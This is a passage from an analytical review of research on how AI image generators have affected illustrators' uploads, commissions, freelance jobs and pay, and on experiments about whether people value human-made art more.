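The result for bookmarks is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result for uploads is weaker, since chance would produce a relationship at least that strong about one time in thirteen. AI users may also have chosen franchises that were changing for other reasons. Even so, the pattern suggests viewers moved to AI images faster than artists abandoned those franchises.

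Some artists did adapt. Kim and colleagues identified the 15% of illustrators whose usual tags, the labels that help viewers find a picture, were most popular with AI users. Before the launch, about a fifth of the tags these illustrators used were among those most crowded with AI images, and that share then fell by two or three percentage points. Illustrators in the most crowded franchises also began to draw from slightly more franchises, about one extra a month for every seventeen artists. Someone who had drawn only Pokémon might add Naruto. The researchers couldn't collect the pictures, so an artist who dropped the tag "black hair" may have kept drawing black hair.

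The comparison between illustrators and comic artists worked only because the models of 2022 had a weakness that developers have since largely fixed. This doesn't undermine the estimates, because the data end in March 2023, when the weakness was still there. But the same method wouldn't work today. If image models now took a third of the audience from both illustrators and comic artists, the comparison would show no effect, because both groups would have lost the same share. The comic artists were probably safe only for a while. The 10.1% is also a poor guide to the effect of current models, because it measures the response to an early model over its first six months.

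### Competition or fear of training on DeviantArt

DeviantArt launched an image generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022, and included its members' artwork in the training data by default. Many artists protested, and within two days the site announced it had reversed the default. Some artists had already closed their accounts or stopped posting.

Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared 4,388 digital artists on the site with 559 craft artists, who make things such as jewellery, dolls and woodwork by hand. None of them used AI, and the site had featured work by all of them before 2021. The digital artists had been publishing about 1.4 works a month. After the launch, they published 21% fewer relative to the craft artists.

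The size of the fall is uncertain. Another standard method gives an estimate of 12%, but on that method the data are also consistent with no fall. Estimates that limit the influence of the most prolific artists range from 10% to 19%. The craft artists also published slightly more after the launch, which widened the gap. But anyone who deleted their account before Lin collected the data is missing, so the true fall could be larger.

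Lin thinks the artists were keeping their work out of the training data. If so, AI images didn't cause the fall in posts by taking buyers or viewers from them. Among 1,467 artists who also posted on Instagram, posts on DeviantArt fell by 24% with no clear change on Instagram, so these artists were probably still making about as many pictures. Views and downloads of each work on DeviantArt didn't clearly fall either. The timing also fits Lin's explanation. Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion were all available to the public by the end of September, but most artists on DeviantArt raised no concerns until November, when the site put their work into a training set.

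Competition could still explain some of this. New AI users were posting hundreds of works a month on DeviantArt, and an artist tired of competing with them there might well have kept posting on Instagram. The estimate for views is also very imprecise, consistent with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of more than a third. A loss of a quarter would matter a great deal to an artist. A different calculation shows each work receiving 22% fewer favourites, though Lin attributes this to a small number of extremely popular works.

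Other cases that Lin describes make fear or anger about training more plausible. On the art site LOFTER, Huang, Fu and Ghose found that artists published 40% to 50% fewer works after the site introduced an image generator, and that they went on publishing less after the site removed it. On a stock-image site, photographers uploaded 40% less after the site released their pictures as a dataset for AI research. Releasing a dataset doesn't show customers any AI images, so competition can't easily explain the drop in uploads.

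Fear and anger are hard to tell apart because an artist who worries about imitation and one who wants to punish the site would both stop posting. Either motive could also explain some of the fall in uploads on Pixiv, and why some sellers left the stock library before its new rule took effect. But neither can directly explain why viewers bookmarked fewer illustrations on Pixiv or why customers bought fewer human-made stock pictures, because artists don't make those choices.

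### A leaked model and Chinese commissions

Only one of the four studies covers commissions. It uses Mihuashi, a Chinese site where a client posts a description and a budget, then chooses one of the artists who respond. On 6 October 2022, three days after NovelAI's launch, hackers released its model online. This let people in China, who had had little access to image models, make anime pictures for free.

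In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) compared weekly orders for full-length anime characters, which an image model drew well, with orders for wallpaper, which they thought it could not draw in enough detail. They reported that the average price fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%.

Those three figures can't all be right. Suppose clients used to place 100 orders at 100 yuan each, spending 10,000 yuan. With 121% more orders at a price 64% lower, they would place 221 orders at 36 yuan each and spend about 8,000 yuan. Revenue would have fallen by a fifth. As with the stock library, the authors took logarithmic changes for percentages, and converting them solves the problem:

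| | Published change | Logarithmic change | Converted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −64% | −0.643 | −47% |
| Number of orders | +121% | +1.21 | +235% |
| Total revenue | +56% | +0.567 | +76% |

The client now places 335 orders at about 52.6 yuan each and spends roughly 17,600 yuan in total, 76% more than before. The corrected figures are more favorable to artists than the published ones. The extra orders more than made up for the lower price, so demand was elastic.

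The price here is the low end of the client's posted budget, and only about a third of the orders were completed. For completed orders alone, Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that the average price fell less, by 39%, and that revenue nearly doubled.

The average price could also have dropped without artists halving their fees, because most of the growth came from people who wanted a picture for personal use and had smaller budgets. If ten businesses each offer 1,000 yuan and then twenty fans arrive who each offer 300, the average falls to about 533 yuan, though every business is paying as much as before. On Mihuashi, the average price of commercial orders fell by only about 9%, and their number rose by 48%.

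Personal orders for anime characters increased about nineteenfold, from what must have been a small base. It isn't obvious why people who could make pictures for free would hire artists so much more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model met simple needs cheaply, but that clients still wanted an artist to adjust the result. That was plausible in 2022, when models were bad at small revisions. However, the data don't show which artists used AI, and something else could have caused the increase that autumn. For example, the site might have made small personal orders for character art easier to post.

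The study compares only two categories, so it cannot separate the effect of the leak from that of any other event that affected one of them. Zhang and colleagues report margins of error of practically zero, but these result from having only two categories and do not account for such events.

Artists who had joined before October 2022 completed 97% of orders after the leak, so newcomers with image models hadn't taken over. But the data end in February 2023, less than five months later, which gave newcomers little time to build a record that clients would trust. It is also unclear how much better off the established artists were. An artist with 235% more orders but only 76% more revenue earns less per hour unless the average order takes only a little over half as long as before. Small personal orders may well be that quick, especially if a model produces the first version.

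### From platforms to commissions and galleries

The most consistent finding across the studies is that the average picture did worse after AI images arrived. The average stock picture sold less often, the average illustration on Pixiv got fewer bookmarks, and the average character commission on Mihuashi had a lower price. DeviantArt may be an exception, because views there didn't clearly fall. Human artists on Pixiv also moved away from the most crowded subjects, and, according to the Ryan Institute's abstract, human sellers on the stock site moved into niches.

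The studies disagree about whether human artists as a group lost paid work. Sales of human-made stock pictures fell by about 30%, while established artists on the Chinese platform Mihuashi completed more orders and earned more in total. This is most likely because the buyers needed different things. A stock library customer can use a finished AI image without involving an artist, but a Mihuashi client in 2022 still needed someone to follow a brief and make changes. If so, the encouraging Mihuashi result probably applies less today, because image models have become much better at those tasks.

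Uploads are weak evidence about income. An illustrator may post less because she is discouraged, has moved to another site, or is busy with work for a publisher. Attention matters more to income, since many artists find clients through the pictures they post. Losing 30% of their bookmarks could eventually reduce their commissions, but none of the four studies measured both the attention artists received and the commissions they later got.

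Stock sales measure what buyers choose, but stock customers are among those who care least about who made a picture. So the 32% fall in sales of human-made images is probably a fair guide to what illustrators who draw generic website pictures can expect. It is a much poorer guide to demand for magazine covers and character designs, where clients care more about who the artist is. Freelance hiring sites record work that is closer to ordinary commissions. Stock figures also miss some losses, because a business that used to commission an illustrator and now makes its own pictures with AI may never visit a stock library.

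None of the studies includes gallery sales, and the stock library is a poor guide to them because its price is fixed. A famous photographer's sunset costs no more there than a beginner's, so buyers can't pay extra for a name as they do in galleries.

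## Whether commissions, jobs and pay have fallen

Unlike customers of a stock library, clients on Upwork, one of the largest freelance sites, hire people, usually for small jobs they can do from home. The site displays each freelancer's past jobs and earnings, so economists can look for lost work there without asking artists why clients stopped hiring them.

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) collected the work histories of about 81,000 Upwork freelancers. They compared people who sold design, image editing or art with people whose work had little to do with pictures, before and after OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Midjourney followed in July.

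### Designers and artists on Upwork

Relative to the comparison group, freelancers who did image work had 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. In a separate comparison around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, writers had 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less. The two groups lost work at different times, each after the arrival of a tool that could do part of their job, so coincidence is a less likely explanation.

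The 2.1% estimate for the fall in jobs is probably too low. Most Upwork freelancers start no new job in a given month, and zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues used a substitute, the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(*x* + √(*x*² + 1)). A change in this function is close to a percentage change when *x* is large, but not when *x* is zero or one. Two of their other estimates are easier to interpret. The share of image freelancers who started any job in a month fell by 1.4 percentage points, or roughly 6%, since about 24% of the sample started one in a typical month. Those who did find work had about 2% fewer jobs, though this estimate is less certain. Together these imply that jobs fell by 7% or 8%. The 5.2% estimate for earnings is only a rough guide because it has the same problem, and it would even change if the researchers had counted in cents instead of dollars.

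The profiles date from April 2023, so anyone who had closed their account by then is missing, which probably makes the losses look smaller. On the other hand, an illustrator who had moved to better clients elsewhere but left her profile up would look like someone who had lost work. The results also describe the response to early models in their first months. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a later account by the same researchers, says the declines were still growing when their data ended.

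### Whether a good record helped

Hui and colleagues found no clear sign that a stronger record on Upwork protected image freelancers. They looked at the success rate, hourly rate and "Top Rated" badge that Upwork shows clients, and at how much each freelancer had earned on the site, how many jobs they had done and how much experience their clients had asked for. Freelancers who ranked higher on earnings, experience or success rate lost more than those who ranked lower.

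The estimates imply that a designer who had earned $5,000 on the site lost a noticeable amount of work, while one who had earned $100 lost almost none. But the second designer had hardly any work to lose. If both had lost the same percentage of their jobs, the busier designer's loss would still look bigger on the scale the researchers used. So the study is fairly good evidence that successful freelancers lost work, and much weaker evidence that they were hit harder than beginners. (The paper's text says that each extra 1% of past earnings cost image freelancers a further 1.1% of their jobs. At that rate, someone with twice the earnings would have lost everything. The coefficient implies an effect about a hundred times smaller.)

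Brookings suggests that image models let weaker freelancers produce work close to the quality of the best, so clients saw less reason to pay extra. According to the original paper, the better freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices much.

An Upwork record shows that a designer delivers what the brief asks for, not that anyone wants a picture because she drew it, so the Upwork result may be limited evidence about whether reputation protects artists. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, argues that online freelancers with commodified skills are struggling while those with complex expertise adapt. That is compatible with the Upwork result, since a designer can have five stars for making routine logos.

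### A 17% fall in job postings

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, measured demand using 1.2 million job postings by clients on a large, unnamed freelance site from July 2021 to July 2023. After image models arrived, postings for graphic design fell by 18.5% and those for 3D modelling by 15.6%, relative to postings for data entry, audio and video work. The relative fall for the two together was 17%, and the version published in *Management Science* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) gives the same figure.

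This figure is one of the most quoted in the debate, but a table in the working paper suggests that it should be read with caution. Image work rose from 27.6% to 30.2% of all postings, and the comparison jobs rose from 12.2% to 13.5%. Both shares grew by about a tenth, so in a simple count of postings, image work fell only about 1% relative to the comparison jobs.

The 17% estimate seems to be an average that gives 61 countries equal weight, however few clients post in each. It also seems to weight data entry, audio and video equally, though data entry had nearly ten times as many postings as audio. This affects the estimate because the three categories changed by different amounts. In the average country, graphic design did about 10% worse than data entry and 25% worse than audio.

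The use of logarithms may also be part of the problem here. Some countries had weeks with no audio postings, and zero has no logarithm, so the usual fix is to add one to every count. This makes changes in small categories look smaller. For example, a 30% drop from 20 postings a week to 14 would look like 29%, but a 30% drop from one posting every week to one posting in seven weeks out of ten would look like 19%.

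A simple count isn't perfect either, because a few big countries dominate it. Still, the study is better evidence that image postings did badly in many countries than that the market as a whole lost a sixth of its work. According to The Decoder, the games industry was also in crisis at the time, which could explain some of the fall in 3D modelling. By one measure in the working paper, as few as a quarter of postings led to a hire.

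### What has happened to prices

Neither study follows the price of the same job over time. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025, 11 of them in design and media. One former graphic designer said his community used to have an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars, but people were now charging one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. Another freelancer had clients who bargained from the same position as the brewery, offering less and explaining, "I can do this with AI, too."

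Only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices directly, so the interviews show how fees can fall but not how often they do. Hasan also cites a 2025 platform study by Teutloff and colleagues, which found that demand had shifted between skills, clearly rising for some and falling for others. If so, an average for all image work could hide a steep fall in demand for logos and steady demand for harder work.

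### Artists' pay in official statistics

Freelance sites handle only a small part of artists' work. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025), since published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, uses American government statistics from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations. It relies on an index of the share of each occupation's tasks that a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could plausibly do or help with. If AI had hurt artists' pay, one would expect pay to have fallen further in occupations that score higher.

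Makridis found no sign that AI had reduced earnings. In figures reported by employers, earnings did slightly better in the occupations more exposed to AI than in the others, but the difference could easily be chance. The employment results were less clear, with slower growth in the more exposed occupations in 2023 on some versions of the calculation. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis calls the differences modest.

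Employers' figures leave out the self-employed, so Makridis prefers a Census Bureau household survey that includes them. In that survey, earnings in the more exposed occupations rose a little in 2023, then lost some of that gain in 2024. Hours rose more clearly from 2022 and stayed higher. If artists worked longer for about the same money, they earned less per hour.

For illustrators, the biggest problem is the index, which measures what a language model can help with, not what an image model can draw. Music directors and composers score about 0.70, special effects artists and animators 0.54, art directors about 0.50, craft artists about 0.27 and dancers 0.04. An occupation with a low score could still lose a great deal of work to Midjourney. Its losses would then lower the average of the less exposed group and make the more exposed group look better by comparison.

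American statistics also count illustrators in the same occupation as painters and sculptors, the one named in the title of Singulariki's *Will AI replace Fine Artists, Including Painters, Sculptors, and Illustrators?* (2026). So the study is reasonable evidence that artists' pay in general had not collapsed by 2024, but it provides very little evidence about illustrators in particular.

### The 200,000 lost jobs

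Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reported that the United States had lost more than 200,000 creative jobs in four years. The figure, which began to circulate in September 2026, comes from the economics writer Joseph Politano. But Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, wrote that it was "extremely difficult" to prove how many of those jobs were lost because of AI.

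The 200,000 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of jobs by industry, which includes a film company's accountant but not a self-employed illustrator who draws the company's posters. Nearly half of the losses were in film and sound recording, and more than 70,000 were in publishing, where newspapers and magazines have been cutting staff for decades. Politano also includes graphic design, which is closer to illustration, and describes its recent downturn as unusual after calmer years.

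*Fortune* did its own count and got a similar total. *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout* (Gioino, 2026) lists 120,000 jobs lost in film and sound recording, about 29,000 in broadcasting and streaming, and about 40,000 in publishing. The publishing figure stops in 2025, which may partly explain why it is so much lower than Politano's.

Film has had many other troubles. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this*, employment in film production peaked at 289,000 in October 2022 and has recently been about 100,000 lower, with strikes contributing to the decline from 2023. Axios (2026) also points to the end of the streaming boom, company mergers and production moving abroad. The peak happened to come a month before ChatGPT's release, and measuring from it makes the fall look as large as possible.

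Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every digital part of the arts is losing jobs while live entertainment is growing. This is a rough difference-in-differences, with theatres and concert halls as the comparison group. They are a poor comparison because they had closed during the pandemic and were probably still recovering in 2022, just as streaming companies were about to cut back. The gap between live and digital jobs would therefore have widened even without AI.

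Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) reports that California lost about 114,000 creative jobs, or 14%, between late 2022 and 2025, and concludes that AI was not responsible. Its best evidence is that the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI grew faster than the state's economy. Artists, writers and software developers gained jobs, while actors and dancers lost them.

This is a good reason to doubt that AI caused most of California's losses, but it doesn't show that AI caused none. "Artists" is again a broad group, and an occupation can keep growing even if AI slows its growth. Otis College also attributes half of the 114,000 to conditions in California and half to industry-wide trends. Those trends would include any job cuts that image models had caused in every state, so this split can't rule out such cuts.

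### Why the records disagree

| Records | What they count | Latest data | Can they separate AI from other causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Freelancers' jobs and earnings on Upwork | April 2023 | Partly |
| Demirci and colleagues | Clients' postings on a freelance site | July 2023 | Partly |
| Makridis | Artists' pay, jobs and hours | 2024 | Partly, but for language models |
| Otis College | Creative jobs in California | 2025 | Hardly |
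| Politano | Jobs in creative industries | 2026 | No |

The studies that come closest to isolating AI's effect have the oldest data, which ends in 2023, before image models became good at the routine parts of a commission. The counts that run up to 2026 can't be used to separate the effect of AI from that of a strike.

Freelancers may also lose work well before employees lose jobs. Otis College interviewed more than 20 creative professionals, and none said that AI had replaced a whole role, though it had replaced particular tasks. If a model makes a banner, a salaried designer still has other work, but a freelancer may have lost the entire job. Brookings gives this as a reason why conventional employment statistics can miss AI's early effects. A 7% loss of jobs on Upwork is therefore compatible with stable employment among salaried artists.

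An invented illustrator, Rosa, shows how much all of these records can miss. In 2022 she did 40 jobs for magazines and games companies at $1,000 each. In 2025 she did 32 at $800, so her income fell from $40,000 to $25,600, or 36%. She was never on a payroll, so she is not one of Politano's 200,000. Her clients email her, so no freelance site recorded the change. The household survey might include her, but it groups illustrators with painters and sculptors. If a fifth of that group were illustrators, all of them lost 36% and everyone in the group had started with a similar income, the group's average would fall by about 7%, which a bad year for galleries could also cause.

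If Rosa quits to become a teacher, average pay among artists could even rise. Suppose three illustrators earn $10,000, $30,000 and $50,000, an average of $30,000. Each then loses a tenth of their income, and the poorest quits. The other two now earn $27,000 and $45,000, so the average has risen by 20% to $36,000 even though both earn less than before. Makridis's finding that earnings held steady doesn't rule out a similar effect, especially as employment may have grown more slowly in the same occupations.

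Payroll counts can also overstate the loss of work. *NYC's creative workers are increasingly self-employed, report says* (Frishberg, 2026) describes research by the Center for an Urban Future, a New York think tank. Since 2019, employment in the city's creative industries has fallen by about 6%, while the number of self-employed creative workers has risen by 12%. Some former employees may be doing similar work as freelancers, though probably with less security and no employer health insurance.

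Even "independent artists", the payroll category that sounds most relevant, is a misleading guide to illustrators' jobs. Wilkins reports a steep fall in jobs for independent artists, but people on payrolls in that industry in New York City earned an average of more than $200,000 in 2022, according to the NYC Comptroller's *Spotlight*. Very few illustrators earn close to that, so the category must consist mostly of other people, or of a few stars.

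No official record confirms the survey finding that 46% of British illustrators have lost work to AI, but none of the records here could have shown it to be wrong either. Rosa would have told the survey that she had lost work, but her losses would appear in almost none of the datasets in the table.

### Records that would settle it

Clients hold the most useful records. A magazine publisher knows how many illustrations it has commissioned each year since 2019, what it paid for each and whether it now prints AI images in their place. Illustration agencies have similar records of fees and licences. With data from a few hundred clients, economists could compare those that adopted image models with similar ones that didn't. Some publishers discourage AI for legal reasons or because their readers dislike it, and they could serve as a comparison group. The comparison would be imperfect, because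 a publisher short of money is more likely both to adopt AI and to cut its art budget.

The records would need to include fees and licence terms as well as the number of commissions. A publisher that bought 100 pictures in 2021 and another 100 in 2026 might have paid a third less for each in 2026, or asked for the copyright at the old price. Hasan suggests two measures that freelance sites could already provide: what clients offer for the same type of task over time, and the share of jobs that new accounts win, which would show whether beginners can still find work.

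Tax records could be used to measure changes in illustrators' income, as clients' records could for commissions, if a tax authority could identify illustrators separately and follow the same people for several years, including those who leave the profession. Following those who leave would keep average income from appearing to rise just because the lowest earners had quit.

These records could also help to decide between the three views. If commissions fell mainly at clients that had adopted image models, that would support the view that the models take illustrators' work. If well-known illustrators kept their fees while others doing similar jobs for the same clients lost theirs, that would be evidence that reputation protects illustrators. If clients that adopted the models spent more on human illustrators in total, that would support the optimists in a way that Adobe's count of job advertisements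 couldn't.

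## Whether people value a picture more when a person made it

Records of jobs and pay can show that a client stopped hiring an illustrator, but not whether anyone minded that the new pictures came from a model. To study this, psychologists and economists run experiments that look for a human premium, which is the extra amount people will pay for a picture, or the higher rating they give it, because they believe a person made it. A large premium would let artists keep customers even when AI images look just as good, provided it affects what people buy and not only how they answer questionnaires.

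### Changing only the label

Researchers could show 200 people the same picture of a harbour at dawn, tell a random half that a painter made it and the rest that an AI did, and ask everyone to rate it from 1 to 5. In this invented example, the first group gives it 3.6 on average and the second gives it 3.2. Because everyone saw the same picture and the labels were assigned at random, the label caused the gap of 0.4 unless the groups differed by luck.

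In a label experiment, the pictures are identical and only people's beliefs about who made them change. Philosophers' imaginary cases about forgery also use identical works. Ordinary sales can't separate authorship from output. If a gallery's paintings cost more than AI prints, the buyers may care about the painters, but the paintings may also be bigger or better.

People who are told that a person painted a picture may also assume that it took a week and that no other copy exists. Any difference in how they value pictures labelled as human-made and AI-made therefore measures the combined effect of all these assumptions. People who see both labels in one session may also guess what the researchers are looking for and answer accordingly.

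*Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the best-known early experiments of this kind. People rated pictures higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth when they were labelled as made by a person. All the pictures were AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *People like human art more than AI art, but it's complicated*.

*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 people. According to a summary by Columbia Business School, the researchers chose 28 pictures. Half were lesser-known works by artists such as Paul Gauguin and Andy Warhol, and half were AI images in similar styles. In an initial test, people generally couldn't tell which were which, even when they felt sure they could.

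People valued the art 62% lower when it had an AI label, though they were judging its value, not buying it. The bias also appeared among people who said they couldn't tell the AI art from the human art, and it applied to pictures they believed a person and an AI had made together.

People also thought more highly of human creativity when they saw pictures labelled as human-made beside pictures labelled as AI-made. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, from the same research, describes a similar effect for work made jointly by a person and an AI. People gave the person more credit if they had first considered art that an AI made alone. A painter might therefore benefit more from showing her work near AI images than in a gallery that has none.

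De Rooij (2025), in *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, pooled 49 estimates from 26 studies of how people judge a work's meaning, and found that knowing that AI was used lowered those judgements moderately. The effects on beauty and liking were small. Results varied widely between studies, even after he allowed for differences such as viewers' age and the style of art, so he doubts that the bias is a fixed part of how people respond to AI art. PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep* reports that the bias seemed particularly strong in online studies, and that de Rooij plans to test it in galleries and museums. If the bias is weaker there, the online experiments will have exaggerated how much it helps fine artists.

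### When people have to pay

People can rate a picture highly, or tell a survey that human art deserves more money, without spending anything. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people act on such preferences. They gave 654 people part of a short story, labelled as human or AI writing, then measured how much money people would give up, or how much work they would do, to read the rest. The AI label lowered people's ratings of the story. But it didn't change how long they spent reading or how much they would pay or work to finish it, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more. A story may be an unusually hard test of the preference, because a reader who wants to know how it ends has a reason to pay regardless of who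 wrote it.

In *Valuing AI Art*, Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) set out to choose human and AI pictures that people couldn't tell apart and auction them in a laboratory. The title of their 2025 working paper describes the result as "consumer indifference between human and AI production".

Indifference is hard to establish, because natural variation between bidders can mask a small premium. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for a larger follow-up, describes an auction in which each bidder has £12 and groups of four make secret bids for art prints or for mugs printed with haiku. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. The plan called for 252 people for each combination of item and label. Judging by how much bids varied in the first study, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 58p in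 the average bid, so a premium of 20p would probably go unnoticed. The team has since published the follow-up as *A Silver Lining?* (Lane, Pickard and colleagues, 2026). The earlier paper was called *No silver lining*, so the team may no longer conclude that people are indifferent.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, studied computer games. Amateurs and creative professionals designed simple games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others without human help. Buyers could pay up to $1 to play one of these games for at least a minute instead of a basic version. In the first of three studies, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. They also offered more for the AI's games than for the professionals', although the professionals had expected their own games to draw offers 17 cents higher than the AI's.

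Labels showing whether a person or an AI had designed a game hardly affected what buyers would pay. Across the studies, people who didn't know who had designed a game offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human ones, and those who did know offered 6.0 cents more. Buyers had noticed the labels, since those in the third study later remembered them correctly for 93% of games. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

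This is good evidence against a large human premium for a minute's entertainment, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. The published figures imply a margin of error of about six cents in either direction, so the premium could be nearly seven cents, almost a fifth of the 37-cent price. The human designers had also worked with AI, and buyers knew it. A customer who would pay extra for a hand-drawn picture might not care whether a person or another AI gave the instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt how far their results apply to markets with stars, such as music and books, and suggest that buyers might care more if they got to know the maker.

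In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas describes an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for physical art prints, some of them the only copy and others one of many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one. Imas attributes the difference to people thinking of anything an AI helped to make as reproducible, however few copies the seller promises.

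The 44% is a premium for exclusivity, not for human authorship. If people would pay £20 for one of many copies of a print, whether a person or an AI made it, the only copy would be worth £28.80 if a person made it and £24.20 if an AI did. The human-made print would be worth 19% more. That is encouraging for artists who sell originals, but an illustrator whose picture is printed on 10,000 book covers can't charge for exclusivity.

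### Telling AI pictures from human ones

Most pictures people see have no label, so viewers have to work out for themselves who made them. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* gives the results of a test that the blogger Scott Alexander ran in 2024. About 11,000 people looked at 50 pictures, from Renaissance panels to digital art, and said whether a person or an AI had made each one. The median score was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

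Some people did much better. Professional artists averaged 66%, and those who hated AI art averaged 68%. Five people got 49 right, which is almost impossible by luck even among 11,000 people. One digital artist who tried an early version recognised an AI picture of a ruined gateway by its mismatched discs and by arches that trailed off halfway. In a human picture, she said, "the details have logic to them". So trained viewers can find differences that most people miss, as Goodman argued about forgeries.

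Many of the mistakes came from judging by style. If half the pictures in each style had been made by people, viewers would have called about 75% of those in nineteenth-century styles human, but only 31% of the digital art. Digital illustrators have reason to worry, because viewers who expect digital art to be AI will often misjudge pictures that a person drew.

The test was harder than spotting AI pictures in everyday life was in 2024. Alexander avoided AI pictures with garbled text, misshapen hands or the glossy look that many people associate with AI. He also avoided human works with obvious signs of a human maker, such as readable text. Models have since become much better at lettering, so pictures as hard to identify as his are probably far more common now.

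*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the answers. People thought a human had made 63% of the human pictures and 42% of the AI ones. A participant was 22 percentage points more likely to think a person had made a picture if it was their favourite, after allowing for how human it looked to everyone else and how often that participant answered "human". The effect was about as strong for AI pictures as for human ones.

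People may enjoy a picture more once they believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. Chen and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, but they found a similar pattern in an experiment with poems, where readers gave their ratings before guessing the author.

Even among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% picked an AI picture as their favourite, and four in five of that 47% believed a person had made it. Alexander concluded that most people slightly preferred the AI pictures. The preference was indeed slight, since AI pictures were 55.6% of the favourites in Chen and colleagues' analysis and just over half of the pictures in the test. The AI pictures were also the best of many submissions, so the result is weak evidence about the average AI image.

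People can also notice a difference between human and AI pictures and like the AI ones more. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues showed people pairs of artworks, one made by a human and one by OpenAI's DALL-E 2. One group chose the picture they preferred, which was more often the AI one. A separate group tried to spot the AI picture and did better than chance.

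DALL-E 2 dates from 2022, so these results may understate how well current models do. Conlon and Schwardmann's test used AI systems from 2026, but for games rather than pictures. Buyers who hadn't seen a label put the chance that a human had designed a game at 59.3% for the AI's games and 58.2% for the human ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart.

If buyers can't tell by looking whether a person made a picture, artists benefit from the human premium only when buyers have a trustworthy way to find out. Without one, a customer willing to pay extra for human art may pay it to someone who used an image model.

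### Why people might care who made it

Effort is one likely reason. Justin Kruger and colleagues, in *The Effort Heuristic* (2004), asked people to compare two abstract paintings. They told some people that the first had taken four hours and the second 26, and told others the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer. An AI image takes seconds, so people who judge by effort should value it less, and *Struggle Premium* interprets its survey that way.

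If effort alone explained the premium, an artist who spent a month refining AI images would earn a larger one than an artist who made a brilliant sketch in five minutes. Artists who use AI may benefit from their effort if they make it visible. *Struggle Premium* cites a finding by Yusa and colleagues that emphasising the human labour in AI-assisted art made it seem more authentic than adding imperfections did.

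A machine's effort can impress people too. Bellaiche and colleagues cite work by Chamberlain and colleagues in which people who saw a robot making a picture were less biased against its art. People may see more effort in a machine dragging a pencil over paper than in a calculation they can't watch.

In five experiments for *Art and Authenticity* (2012), George Newman and Paul Bloom asked people about imaginary cases in which somebody duplicates an original object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture. They concluded that people value an original artwork partly as a unique creative act and partly because the artist physically touched it. This fits Imas's results for prints. But in other experiments, Imas and Kristof Madarász found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, couldn't have it. So part of what looks like respect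 for an artist's original may be pleasure in owning something that other people can't.

Intention also matters. A viewer who believes that a person made the harbour picture can ask why the painter chose dawn, or whether she grew up there. In Bellaiche and colleagues' second study, people were more likely to believe there was a story behind a picture labelled as human-made, and to value that story, which in turn made them enjoy the picture more. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of earlier psychology research, found that background information, including what an artist meant to convey, tends to increase people's understanding and interest more than their pleasure. Columbia Business School's *Why AI art leaves us unimpressed* describes Rebecca Ponde de Leon and Mike White's related hypothesis that people reflect less deeply on art when they believe an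 AI made it. If intention is important, that would help explain why de Rooij found a larger effect on judgements of meaning than on judgements of beauty.

Some of the gap may come from dislike of AI rather than a preference for human work. To separate the two, researchers need a third group that sees the picture without a label. If the harbour picture scores 3.4 with no label, 3.8 with a human label and 3.4 with an AI label, people are rewarding the human. If it scores 3.4 with no label, 3.4 with a human label and 3.0 with an AI label, they are penalising the AI.

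Researchers have found signs of both a preference for human-made work and a penalty for AI work. According to MIT Sloan, Yunhao Zhang and a colleague found in *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* that people favoured human-made commercial content but were not averse to AI content. Horton and colleagues' results look more like a penalty, since, by Columbia's account, people valued human-made work more only when they saw it beside AI work. If people mainly penalise AI, an illustrator gains little from advertising her work as human-made in a shop where nobody sells AI images, and a seller who doesn't disclose using AI avoids the penalty.

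Moral objections to AI don't necessarily make its pictures look worse. In experiments that researchers described in Scientific American, learning how developers make AI art affected people's ethical judgements of it but not how attractive they found the pictures. Hearing that some of the art had been exhibited, sold or praised didn't make it more acceptable to them. Someone with moral objections might refuse to buy an AI print she finds beautiful.

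### From a preference to an artist's fee

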